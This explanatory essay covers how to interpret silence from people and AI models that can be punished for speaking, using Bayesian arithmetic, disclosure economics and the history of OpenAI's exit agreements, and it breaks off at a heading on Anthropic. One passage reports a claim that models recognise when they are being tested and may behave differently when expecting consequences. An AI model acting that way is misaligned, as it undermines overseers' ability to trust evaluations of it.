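# How to interpret the silence of people and AI models that can be punished for speaking

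## What it means to be silent under threat

Some people, organisations and AI systems have information that outsiders want, and face a penalty for revealing it. The penalty may be a lost job, forfeited shares, a lawsuit or prison; for an AI model, it may be a correction during training. To interpret such a source's silence, an observer has to judge how likely the source was to stay quiet if it had something to tell, and compare that with how likely it was to stay quiet if it had nothing. A threat makes the comparison hard because it can keep the source quiet in both cases.

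In an invented example, a researcher resigns from an AI company after three years of testing its models for dangerous behaviour. In her farewell post she thanks her colleagues by name, calls the latest model the best product she has ever worked on and wishes everyone luck, but she says nothing about safety.

Some readers will conclude that the expert had nothing to report, since she would surely have spoken up if she had seen something alarming. Others will conclude that there was something to hide, since she left out the subject she knows best. Neither group knows that she owns two million dollars' worth of shares in the company. Her exit contract, much like OpenAI's former exit agreements, lets the company take them back if she criticises it.

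Her post is reassuring only if she would have been willing to voice serious worries. With two million dollars at stake, many people who had such worries would have written the same post.

On the suspicious reading, her omission was a free choice, and people do judge that kind of choice harshly. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on withholding. In one of them, which PBS described, people acting as employers compared a candidate who admitted to having received an F with a candidate who left the question unanswered. The silent candidate's grade could not have been worse than an F, yet the employers picked the one who admitted the F 89% of the time. But the experiments also showed that these negative judgments emerge when the hiding is voluntary, and the researcher's contract takes away much of her choice. She could still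 have praised the safety work, and it is reasonable to wonder why she didn't. But the missing praise is weak evidence, because a cautious person with that contract might avoid the whole subject, and many farewell posts leave out most of what their writers did.

The prospect of losing money does not silence everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the technology could kill everyone. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, though he still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees, who still had jobs there to lose, publicly agreed with him. So the silence of a person under threat can be slight evidence that they are not alarmed, because an alarmed person sometimes speaks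 despite the threat. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That remark is much stronger evidence than the invented researcher's silence, because Coxon was willing to criticise the company.

In *Two Concepts of Free Speech* (2018), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that silence communicates something definite only where law and social norms protect speech. Where they do, others may presume that a person who raises no objection is content. Without that protection, the same silence may come from fear of reprisal, and powerful people can interpret it however it suits them. Pettit's extreme cases are North Korea today, China under Mao and Nazi Germany, where the authorities could pass off the silence of a frightened public as consent or even adulation. On a much smaller scale, a company also gives silence a convenient but unjustified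 meaning when it cites its quiet former staff as proof of its good conduct, and so does a critic who counts every quiet former employee as a suppressed whistleblower.

### Bound speakers, free speakers and selective silence

A *bound speaker* is a source that can be punished for saying something that a rule, contract, order or instruction forbids. A *free speaker* knows similar things but has no such restriction. The same person can be bound on one subject and free on another. For example, a contract might forbid a researcher to criticise her old employer but let her criticise its competitors.

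The power to punish constrains a speaker even if nobody has used it. Pettit distinguishes speech that others happen to leave unpunished from speech that they would face real obstacles in punishing. By that standard, a company's assurance that it has never enforced a clause restricting speech does not make the people who signed it free to speak, since the company could still decide to enforce it.

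People who face no punishment for speaking sometimes stay silent too. Elford (2026) notes that "self-censorship" has no settled definition and that judicious silence is often a virtue. A departing researcher with no contract restricting their speech might still think a farewell post is the wrong place to complain.

*Selective silence* means saying nothing on one matter while speaking freely on comparable ones. The researcher's silence about safety stands out because she wrote warmly about her colleagues and the product when she left. If she had posted nothing, her silence about safety would have been part of a general reticence and hardly notable. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), an economic model of an auditor and a manager, shows how the auditor gives meaning to her silence by revealing some information and withholding the rest. In one worked case, her best policy is to stay silent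 only when the quantity is below about 2.61, so a manager who knows the policy and hears nothing can conclude that the number is low.

The auditor in the model chooses her own cut-off, but someone else, usually a lawyer, chooses it for a speaker bound by a contract. What that speaker leaves out may therefore show only what the contract forbids.

### Declining, evading and denying

The researcher wrote her post unprompted. Suppose a reporter now asks her whether the company skipped a safety test before its last launch. She *declines to answer* if she says she will not discuss it. She *evades* if she talks about how hard the testing team worked. She *denies* if she says the company skipped no test. Only the denial commits her to a claim about the test that later evidence could prove false.

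An open refusal to answer is much easier to notice than a vague or evasive reply, but politicians rarely give one. In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) collected 3,574 questions and answers from official transcripts of five Romanian presidents, and trained annotators labelled each reply. In the training portion, which makes up most of the collection, 54.9% of replies were clear answers and 37.7% were ambivalent, ranging from vague or partial answers to outright dodges. Only 7.4% were clear non-replies, and that figure includes claims of ignorance and requests for clarification as well as refusals. When one interviewer asked whether forests were a matter of national security, the president answered that they were a matter of "national spirit" and that things would improve, which the annotators labelled a deflection.

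Trained readers disagree about what counts as deflection. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the three annotators scored 0.88 for claims of ignorance and 0.36 for deflection. Presidents and former employees are under different pressures, so the percentages will not carry over from one to the other. But an observer who waits for a "no comment" is likely to miss many of the gaps in what people say.

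*Answers and evasions* (Clayman, 2001) examines how people avoid answering questions in more than 100 British and American news interviews. Interviewees who refuse outright nearly always give a reason, and they usually attribute the refusal to circumstances, such as unfinished research or negotiations that have not begun. Interviewees who evade try to keep the audience from noticing, because an audience that notices may infer that there is "something to hide".

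A confidentiality contract often gives people an excellent reason to refuse to answer questions. But some contracts forbid signers to reveal that the contract exists, so explaining the refusal honestly would breach it. A signer may then have to choose between refusing without explanation, which sounds hostile, and being evasive, which sounds shifty. Neither impression is good evidence about the underlying facts.

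Denials also need a close reading. Clayman describes an interviewer pressing a deputy secretary about an exposure that could have brought lawsuits against the government. The deputy secretary seemed responsive throughout, but he kept denying only *widespread* exposure and never ruled out what the interviewer had asked about.

### Three kinds of speaker

The researcher has promised a company by contract not to say certain things, and she could lose money or be sued if she does. An organisation under a secret legal order, such as an internet company that must hand over a customer's data, is forbidden to tell the customer or the public that the order exists. Warrant canaries, which are regularly renewed statements that no such order has arrived, are meant to get around this ban. An AI model under confidential instructions has a system prompt, a text that a developer or business gives it before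 the user's conversation begins, which may include an instruction to keep some or all of the prompt private.

A company threatens the researcher, and it needs a court or control over her shares to carry out the threat. She can work out in advance what she would lose by speaking, and she would feel it. The state enforces the secret order. An organisation has no feelings, but its managers and lawyers can anticipate a fine or a prosecution, and they decide what it publishes.

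The business that writes an AI model's confidential instructions is often not the one that punished the model. The punishment happens in training, when the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts its internal parameters to make low-scoring kinds of answer less likely. By the time a user asks about the instructions, training has usually already changed how the model responds, and the model need not face any further penalty for disclosing them. Whether a model feels anything is an open question. Anticipation is easier to observe, at least in part. Coxon told Axios that models know when they are being tested and think about it, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that can recognise a test might also behave differently when it expects consequences.

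An observer can largely interpret silence without settling what goes on inside the speaker. The researcher stays quiet out of fear and the model because of past training, but in both cases the observer needs to estimate how much the chance of silence depends on whether there is something to tell.

### The dog that did not bark

The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is how likely an observer thought it was before making a new observation. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. Downey defines evidence this way in *Absence of Evidence*, and under this definition silence can be evidence like any other observation.

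The standard example comes from Doyle's Sherlock Holmes story *Silver Blaze*. Someone took a racehorse from its stable at night. There was a dog in the stable, but the two lads asleep in the loft heard no barking. Holmes concluded that the dog knew the visitor well.

Put some invented numbers on it. Suppose Holmes began by giving a one in five chance that the visitor was familiar to the dog, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose too that the dog would stay quiet for nine out of ten familiar visitors and for only one out of ten strangers. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%. All the force of the inference comes from the dog's habit of barking at strangers. With a dog that never barked at anyone the ratio would have been 1, and Holmes would have been left with the one in five he started from. (The lads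 were also sound sleepers, so strictly speaking what Holmes had was a bark that nobody heard.)

The stable boy on guard that night in the story also raised no alarm, because somebody had put powdered opium in his supper. He would have slept through a visit from a friend or a stranger, so his silence gave no clue to who had come. But the opium was a clue, because only a strong dish like the curry he was served could cover its taste, and only the trainer and his wife could have chosen the menu. A restriction can therefore be evidence about whoever imposed it, even when the silence it causes is uninformative. The same is true of the researcher's contract, although a clause that most employers use is weak evidence about any one of them.

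Peot and Shachter (2013), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, applied the lesson of the dog that didn't bark to medical diagnosis. A doctor who asks "What is bothering you today?" and hears only about a rash learns more than one who asks "Do you have a rash?", since a patient with severe chest pain would probably have mentioned it. A farewell post resembles an answer to the open question, which is why people read so much into what it leaves out. In Peot and Shachter's worked example, a patient with a rash has a 95% chance of reporting it, and a patient without one has a 19% chance of mentioning that they don't have one. The probability of silence about rashes is therefore 5% for a patient with a rash and 81% for a patient without one. The likelihood ratio is about 0.06, so silence cuts the odds of a rash roughly sixteenfold. For a symptom that patients would seldom mention anyway,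 the ratio is closer to 1 and the doctor learns almost nothing from silence.

Their method assumes that the patient neither lies nor behaves strategically, and a threat undermines that assumption. A pilot with chest pain and a rash may well tell the doctor only about the rash if he would lose his licence for reporting the chest pain.

### The questions to answer, in order

An observer faced with a silence like the researcher's has four questions to work through. The order matters because each answer feeds the next.

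1. What may the speaker not say? The wording of the restriction counts here. A ban on criticism leaves praise open, while a ban on discussing safety work at all closes off both. Until the observer knows which of these applies, there is no way to tell whether the speaker had any choice about the gap.

2. What would a free speaker have said? This is the equivalent of knowing how the dog treats strangers. The best guide is what people with similar knowledge and no restriction have said on similar occasions. If they seldom mention safety when they leave, its absence from one more farewell post means little.

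3. What else explains the gap? Tact, ignorance, a habit of short posts, a new employer's wishes and plain lack of interest can all produce it. Each of them has to be set against the explanation that the observer finds most exciting.

4. What should the observer do with the answer? A modest shift in probability may justify another interview or a request for documents. It seldom justifies a public accusation, and a headline about what the researcher "really meant" could cost her the shares she kept quiet to protect.

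## How much a silence should change your estimate

The arithmetic used for the dog in *Silver Blaze* also works for people. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company is hiding a serious safety problem. An insider then leaves the company and publishes no criticism of it, and the observer wants to update the estimate.

Imagine 1,000 companies that look like this one from outside. About 200 of them have the problem and 800 don't, and one insider leaves each. Multiplying 200 by the chance of silence where there is a problem gives the number of silent insiders who come from bad companies. Multiplying 800 by the chance of silence where there is no problem gives the number who come from good ones. Dividing the bad-company number by the good-company number gives the new odds:

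posterior odds = prior odds × P(silent | problem) ÷ P(silent | no problem)

P(silent | problem) is the probability of silence given that the problem exists. Together with P(silent | no problem), it makes up the likelihood ratio. The prior odds here are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4.

### One silent insider

In this example, a free insider, who has signed nothing, would criticise the company with probability 60% if the problem exists and 5% if it doesn't, since some people complain about safety without good reason. Then 80 of the 200 insiders at bad companies and 760 of the 800 at good ones stay silent. Bad companies therefore account for 80 of the 840 silent insiders, so her silence cuts the observer's estimate by more than half, from 20% to about 9.5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.95, or about 0.42.

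If the insider's contract has a nondisparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it rests on public facts, the chance that she criticizes the company might fall to 3% with a problem and 1% without. The silent insiders would then number 194 at bad companies and 792 at good ones, so the estimated chance of a problem after a silence would be about 19.7%. Silence is about 0.98 times as likely at a bad company as at a good one (0.97 divided by 0.99), so the observer learns almost nothing from it.

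These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get, but you need only one of them to set a lower limit on the ratio. If an insider would criticise a bad company only 3% of the time, the ratio can't fall below 0.97, however rarely she would criticise a good one. Her silence therefore can't bring a 20% estimate below about 19.5%. To judge whether a silence is reassuring, an observer should spend most of the effort estimating the chance that this person would have spoken up about a real problem.

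The clause also deprives the observer of warnings, cutting the number of bad companies that face a critic from 120 of 200 to 6. A company's lawyer could fairly reply that it also stops 32 of the 40 insiders who would have criticised a good company. Either way, the observer can't recover the lost information by examining the silence more closely.

### Praise that never comes

A nondisparagement clause bans criticism but not praise, so missing praise is still evidence. Suppose an insider would volunteer praise of the company's safety work with probability 70% if there is no problem and 30% if there is one. Some insiders would still praise a company with a problem because they don't know about it or because they own shares. If 200 of 1,000 companies have a problem, praise will be missing at 140 of them and at 240 of the other 800. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so missing praise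 raises the estimated probability of a problem from 20% to about 37%.

The table combines these figures with the earlier ones. It assumes that the clause doesn't change how often people praise, and that nobody both praises and criticises.

| Insider | Criticises | Praises safety | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, problem exists | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Free, no problem | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Bound, problem exists | 3% | 30% | 67% |
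| Bound, no problem | 1% | 70% | 29% |

If a free insider leaves without mentioning safety, the estimate falls to about 9%, because most people in her position who knew of a problem would have criticised the company. The same exit by a bound insider raises the estimate to about 37%, because the people who would have criticised the company now leave silently and are counted in the last column.

That large effect depends on praise being common. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) has a formula for a similar one-sided silence, in which a forecaster sometimes learns that a peer agrees with a forecast but never learns that a peer disagrees. Adapted to the insider, the formula gives missing praise a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.3*a*) ÷ (1 − 0.7*a*), where *a* is the chance that someone with a good opinion of the company's safety work says so in public. The ratio is the 2.3 used above when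 *a* is 1, and it falls to 1 when *a* is 0.

Habit lowers *a*. If only one in ten satisfied leavers mentions safety, the missing praise raises the estimate from 20% to 20.7%, which is too small a change to be worth writing about. Caution also lowers *a*. If half of the satisfied leavers avoid the subject because they have just signed a contract, the estimate rises to about 25%.

Once outsiders start to count missing praise, a company can ask departing staff for praise or make it a condition of the exit payment. If 95% of leavers comply whether or not there is a problem, praise and its absence both have a ratio of 1. But suppose a few people refuse because of a guilty conscience, so that 98% of leavers from good companies comply and 90% from bad ones do. Praise then lowers the estimate only from 20% to 18.7%, while a refusal raises it to about 56%. However, some people refuse because they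 dislike having their words chosen for them, and a handful of them would be enough to make the inference unreliable. Posts written before outsiders started counting are therefore better evidence than later ones.

### Why theory expects the worst of silence

Economists have a much harsher theory of silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may label it or leave it blank, but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should conclude that a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six.

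For example, suppose sellers have quality scores from 1 to 5, each equally common, and buyers at first treat a silent seller as average, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 lose money by staying silent, so they disclose. The remaining silent sellers have an average score of 2. Once buyers adjust to that, the sellers with a 3 have a reason to disclose too. The average among those left is then 1.5, so the sellers with a 2 also disclose. In the end only the sellers with a 1 stay silent, and everyone knows that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

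Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. The proof relies on the strong assumption, which Milgrom states openly, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

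Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. In one equilibrium of that version, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer infers only that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A farewell post is a little like that. If a writer has room for three subjects and chooses her colleagues, the product and her manager, a reader may infer that safety was a less attractive subject than those three, though it could still have been good.

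The unraveling argument applies better to a company's silence than to a former employee's. A company that could easily publish a reassuring test result but doesn't resembles the seller with the blank box. The researcher with two million dollars in shares also gains when people think well of the company, so of everything her post leaves out, praise is the most like the seller's missing label. But Grossman's argument requires claims that a third party can check. He contrasts the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify. Praise such as "The safety team does excellent work" is closer to the doctor's claim.

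### What stops the unraveling

Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure. A higher cost means that news has to be better before anyone will release it (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). In Grossman's apple example, if every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and labelling a box costs as much as 10 apples are worth, sellers with fewer than 20 apples leave the box blank. Buyers pay for 10 apples, the average among blank boxes, so a seller with exactly 20 ends up with the value of 10 whether she labels the box or not. At a cost of 25 apples, sellers with fewer than 50 leave the box blank. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody labels anything, and buyers learn nothing from a blank box because the average is still 50.

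A second obstacle is that listeners can't be sure the speaker knows anything. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye's 1985 article on why managers withhold news, and later work by Jung and Kwon start from the fact that people can't prove their own ignorance. Suppose that a fifth of the apple sellers have never looked inside their boxes, and that labelling is free again. The blank boxes now include those of ignorant sellers, which hold 50 apples on average, and those of sellers hiding a low count, which hold far fewer. Informed sellers disclose their count only if it is above the average for blank boxes, which settles at about 31 apples. If half of the sellers are ignorant, it settles at about 41.

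The same thing happens to the free insider. Suppose there is only an even chance that she worked close enough to the safety tests to know about a problem, and that she criticises 5% of the time if she doesn't know. Her silence then lowers the estimate from 20% to about 15%. If she would certainly have known, it would fall to 9.5%. Job titles and dates of employment can therefore matter as much as contracts.

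Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine both obstacles in one model. Each speaker knows what disclosure would cost them, but the audience can only guess. The model reduces to Verrecchia's if the cost is the same for everyone, and to Dye's if it is either zero or infinite, with ignorance treated as an infinite cost. Costs between zero and infinity can include the risk of a lawsuit.

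One of their results is that full disclosure can survive even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common assumption. If disastrous outcomes are frequent enough, the audience thinks so badly of silence that speakers accept the cost to avoid it. They also fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a model with one fixed cost can't explain but a model with widely varying costs across managers can. Costs vary among former employees too. Two people who signed the same clause may face very different losses if one holds valuable shares and the other had only recently joined.

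Punishment often applies to only one kind of news. The apple seller pays the same price for any label, while a nondisparagement clause punishes criticism but not praise. People under such a clause can still share good news, so a lack of praise can be informative even when a lack of criticism isn't. The missing-praise calculation relies on this. If a contract bans all discussion of safety, a lack of praise isn't informative either.

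Some punishments for speaking, such as damage to a reputation, don't require a contract. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) opens with the economist Roland Fryer's allegation that Harvard colleagues warned him that publishing a finding about police use of force would ruin his career. In Orzach's model, a researcher may have a verifiable fact that would help a dean make a decision. Some researchers are biased, and all of them want to look unbiased. If biased researchers are more likely to have the fact, anyone who presents it looks biased. When researchers care enough about their reputations, they all withhold it. In one example, they do so even though both kinds of researcher and the dean would have preferred the decision the fact supports.

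The model can also produce the opposite result. If unbiased researchers are more likely to have the fact, silence looks suspicious, and a strong concern for reputation leads everyone to disclose it. So an observer needs some idea of what speaking would suggest about the speaker. In a company where people believe that only the disgruntled complain about safety, a contented engineer with a real worry has a reason to keep it to herself.

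Speakers may also be unsure who is listening. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe senders who dislike risk and don't know what their audience wants to hear. Senders with middling news disclose it, while those with extreme news stay silent because it would please one audience and appal another. Bond and Zeng give the example of business schools, where top schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Similarly, lawyers, reporters and a future employer may all read the same farewell post. If its author would keep quiet about both very good and very bad news, her silence suggests that the news was extreme, but not whether it was good or bad.

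### An experiment with senders who risked nothing

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested unraveling in a laboratory with most of these obstacles removed. In their main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds each in anonymous pairs. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could only report the number truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and both knew this.

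In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. The players followed this prediction only partly. In some sessions they kept one role throughout, and in others they switched at random. One group learned the secret number and their own earnings after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Random roles, no feedback | Random roles, feedback |
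|---|---|---|---|
| Senders revealing a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders revealing a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders revealing a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders revealing a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders revealing a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Silent senders usually held low numbers, though often not as low as the theory predicts. In the fixed-role sessions, about half of them held a 1 and another third held a 2. Receivers guessed too high because they underestimated how often senders reveal middling numbers. Senders in those sessions expected silence to draw an average guess of 2.27, very close to the actual 2.24, so hiding a 2 was sensible. Many participants played both roles, and as a group they were better at deciding when to hide a number than at guessing hidden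 ones.

Round-by-round feedback nearly closed the gap between receivers' guesses and the true average. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who had feedback guessed 1.50 on average after a silence, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers in the fixed-role sessions, who had no feedback, were still guessing 2.18 when the true average was 1.59. Neither multiplying the stakes by ten nor providing general statistics on how often senders had revealed each number significantly changed how much receivers lost through bad guesses. In an earlier account on VoxEU, the experimenters described such statistics as effective, but the 2018 revision of their paper reports no significant improvement.

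That is discouraging for people whose work involves interpreting silence. An outsider who interprets a researcher's farewell post may wait years to learn whether there was a problem, and may never find out. That situation is closer to the 45 rounds without feedback, in which people kept making much the same mistake.

These receivers were too trusting, but the experiment doesn't show that the public should be more suspicious of quiet former employees. Its senders always knew their number and could report it without penalty, and the receivers knew this. When a speaker can be punished, an observer could make the opposite error and judge the silence too harshly, like the employers who preferred an admitted F to a blank answer. The senders were also hiding their own bad scores, while a departing insider who keeps quiet about a safety problem is hiding bad information about someone else.

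The disclosure rates also don't transfer to cases where speaking can be punished. Senders revealed a 3 about 80% of the time because doing so paid. We can't infer from that figure what share of engineers would risk a lawsuit.

### Ten silent people

If an observer simply multiplies likelihood ratios, the silence of several former employees counts as overwhelming evidence in a company's favour. Suppose ten insiders leave, all free to speak, and none criticises the company. If each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.42, multiplying all ten lowers the estimate from 20% to about 1 in 23,000.

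Multiplying is correct only if the silences are independent given whether there is a problem. If there is one, learning that one insider kept quiet must not make it more likely that the next one did. This might be nearly true of ten people who were free to speak, worked in different teams and decided separately, but it might not be for ten from the same sales office, because they could all have been equally unaware of the problem.

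A shared contract breaks the condition completely. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that all ten signed the same nondisparagement clause, and otherwise that all ten are free. The observer has to work out the probability of ten silences in each case and average the two:

- If there is a problem, ten bound insiders all stay silent with probability 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, about 74%. Ten free ones do so about once in 10,000 cases. The average is about 37%.
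- If there is no problem, the figures are about 90% for bound insiders and 60% for free ones, with an average of about 75%.

The ratio for the whole group is 0.37 divided by 0.75, or about 0.49, which makes the estimate about 11%. Silence from ten people who may share a contract is slightly less reassuring than silence from one person who certainly has none. Even if the chance of a shared contract is only 10%, the estimate is still about 3%, roughly 650 times the figure from simple multiplication. The ten silences also raise the chance that the contract exists from 50% to about 65%.

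If the observer knows that all ten are bound, their silence should lower the estimate less. Ten independent silences, each with a ratio of 0.98, would bring it down to 16.9%. But people under one contract tend to hear the same rumours about enforcement and may consult the same lawyer. If they all follow that lawyer's advice, their ten silences count as one piece of evidence, and the estimate stays at 19.7%. The right estimate is probably between those two figures.

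Suspicious readers can overcount just as badly. Suppose ten departing employees don't praise the company, and each omission has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Multiplying the ratios gives a 99.9% chance of a hidden problem. But one email from the legal department advising everyone to avoid the subject of safety could explain all ten omissions. If legal departments send that email at good and bad companies alike, the omissions aren't evidence of a problem.

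Even on the most generous assumptions, the silence of ten insiders bound by contract lowers the estimate to 16.9%, while the silence of one well-informed insider who is free to speak lowers it to 9.5%. An observer would do better to check whether any of the ten signed no contract than to look for an eleventh who signed the same one.

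## Finding out what AI company staff may not say

A nondisparagement clause can make an insider's silence almost useless as evidence, so it helps to learn about her contract before interpreting her farewell post. AI companies rarely publish the contracts their staff sign, but former employees, leaked documents and company statements have revealed a good deal about the ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

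To map a restriction, an observer needs answers to six questions:

1. What does it cover? It is worth trying to get the exact wording.
2. Whom does it bind? Companies change their paperwork over the years and use different contracts in different countries. Some restrict only the people who accept severance pay.
3. How long does it last? A ban may end with the job, run for a year or two, or last for life.
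4. May the signer reveal that it exists? If she may not, asking her is little use and the observer needs another source.
5. What does a breach cost? The price might be a lawsuit, forfeited shares, or only the chance to sell those shares.
6. Does the speaker believe that the company will enforce it? Someone who thinks the clause is a bluff may talk freely, while a frightened person may obey a clause that no court would uphold.

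A lawyer who has the contract can answer most of these questions. It is harder to find out what the speaker believes, but this matters more than the contract's wording because people act on the penalty they expect.

The most useful source is usually a person who saw the contract and refused to sign it. Failing that, an observer can ask former staff about the restriction rather than the information it covers. They can answer "Could you criticise the company if you wanted to?" much more safely than "Did it skip a test?"

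### What each clause leaves open

A *nondisclosure agreement* forbids revealing specified information. A *self-concealing clause* forbids the signer from revealing that a restriction exists, so it always accompanies another term. The table compares which statements these two and the nondisparagement clause block.

| May a former employee say this? | Nondisclosure agreement | Nondisparagement clause | Self-concealing clause |
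|---|---|---|---|
| "Their published safety plan is weak." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "They skipped a test in March." (Outsiders don't know this.) | No | No | Yes |
| "Their safety team does excellent work." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I signed a contract, so I can't criticise them." | Usually | Usually | No |

The word "usually" appears twice in the last row because a company might argue that the contract's terms are themselves confidential, or that announcing a ban on criticism counts as criticism.

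What people say can hint at which clause they signed. A former employee who calls a company reckless but gives no particulars may well have a nondisclosure agreement and no nondisparagement clause. One who tells harmless stories about office life but never criticizes the company may have a nondisparagement clause and no nondisclosure agreement, or may have liked the job.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

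In May 2024, OpenAI's two most senior safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and outsiders wondered why so few former staff ever spoke about the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes an explanation from Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, who described an exit agreement that barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Piper thought this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

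The agreement therefore combined all three clauses, lasted for life and carried a huge penalty. It bound only people who had left. Current employees had at most seen a line in their employment contracts about signing a "general release" on departure, so if a reporter had asked one of them in 2023 whether former staff were under a gag, they could honestly have said they didn't know of one. Piper also reported that OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign, although the earlier contract had allowed sixty.

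Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and by one account it made up 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to say that he had lost trust in the company's leadership, and he did. But he still had an ordinary duty of confidentiality, so he couldn't support his criticism with inside details.

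Before Kokotajlo spoke, an outsider could probably have guessed that the agreement existed, though not what was in it. When nearly everyone who leaves a large and controversial company avoids criticising it, a contract they all signed is a more likely explanation than that they were all content. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in February 2024. He posted a short public note about his work without saying why he had left, and when somebody asked him, he replied "no comment". In June he signed an open letter about the industry's risks, so his earlier silence was not a sign of satisfaction.

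OpenAI first told Vox, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. That may well be true, but a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that gets almost everyone to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. According to Gizmodo, documents leaked to Vox then showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity provisions. Signing doesn't prove that they had read every clause, but it makes it harder to believe they didn't know about the provisions.

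OpenAI then began releasing former staff from their agreements, but not all on the same terms. In a memo seen by CNBC, it told former staff that it had not cancelled their vested shares and would not do so, and that it would not enforce nondisparagement terms. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would release former employees unless the nondisparagement promise was mutual. That exception was most likely to affect senior people with the bargaining power to get a promise in return. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who later founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published her own case in July 2024. OpenAI had emailed to release her from two provisions of her exit agreement, though it had released some other people from the whole document. For other papers she had signed, it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" such terms. She was unsure whether the email was legally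 binding, because the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

Those differences matter when someone stays silent. A person with a full release is close to a free speaker, at least on matters of public record. Someone who has only a statement of intent must trust that OpenAI will not change its mind. And because of the self-concealing clause, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the letters had reached everyone, since anybody whom OpenAI had skipped was still under orders not to mention it. (Some former employees have since announced their status on a public list.)

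People who kept their shares might still be unable to sell them. OpenAI was a private company, and its staff could normally sell only at occasional sales that it organised. Piper reported that when some departing employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI warned them instead that it could exclude them from future sales. That threat is nearly as frightening as cancellation to someone whose savings are mostly in company stock.

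### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, while most of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law.

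"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The last commitment, the boldest of the four, addresses nondisclosure agreements, which OpenAI's release letters had left in place.

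Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges might seem thin because the signers' agreements barred them from saying more.

That explanation is fair, but it shouldn't make the signers more credible. People who know damning secrets they can't reveal would write a vague letter, but so would people who have only a general unease. The vagueness is therefore very weak evidence either way. The seven signatures are stronger evidence, because the people who gave their names had careers to lose in a small industry.

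### Anthropic's severance terms

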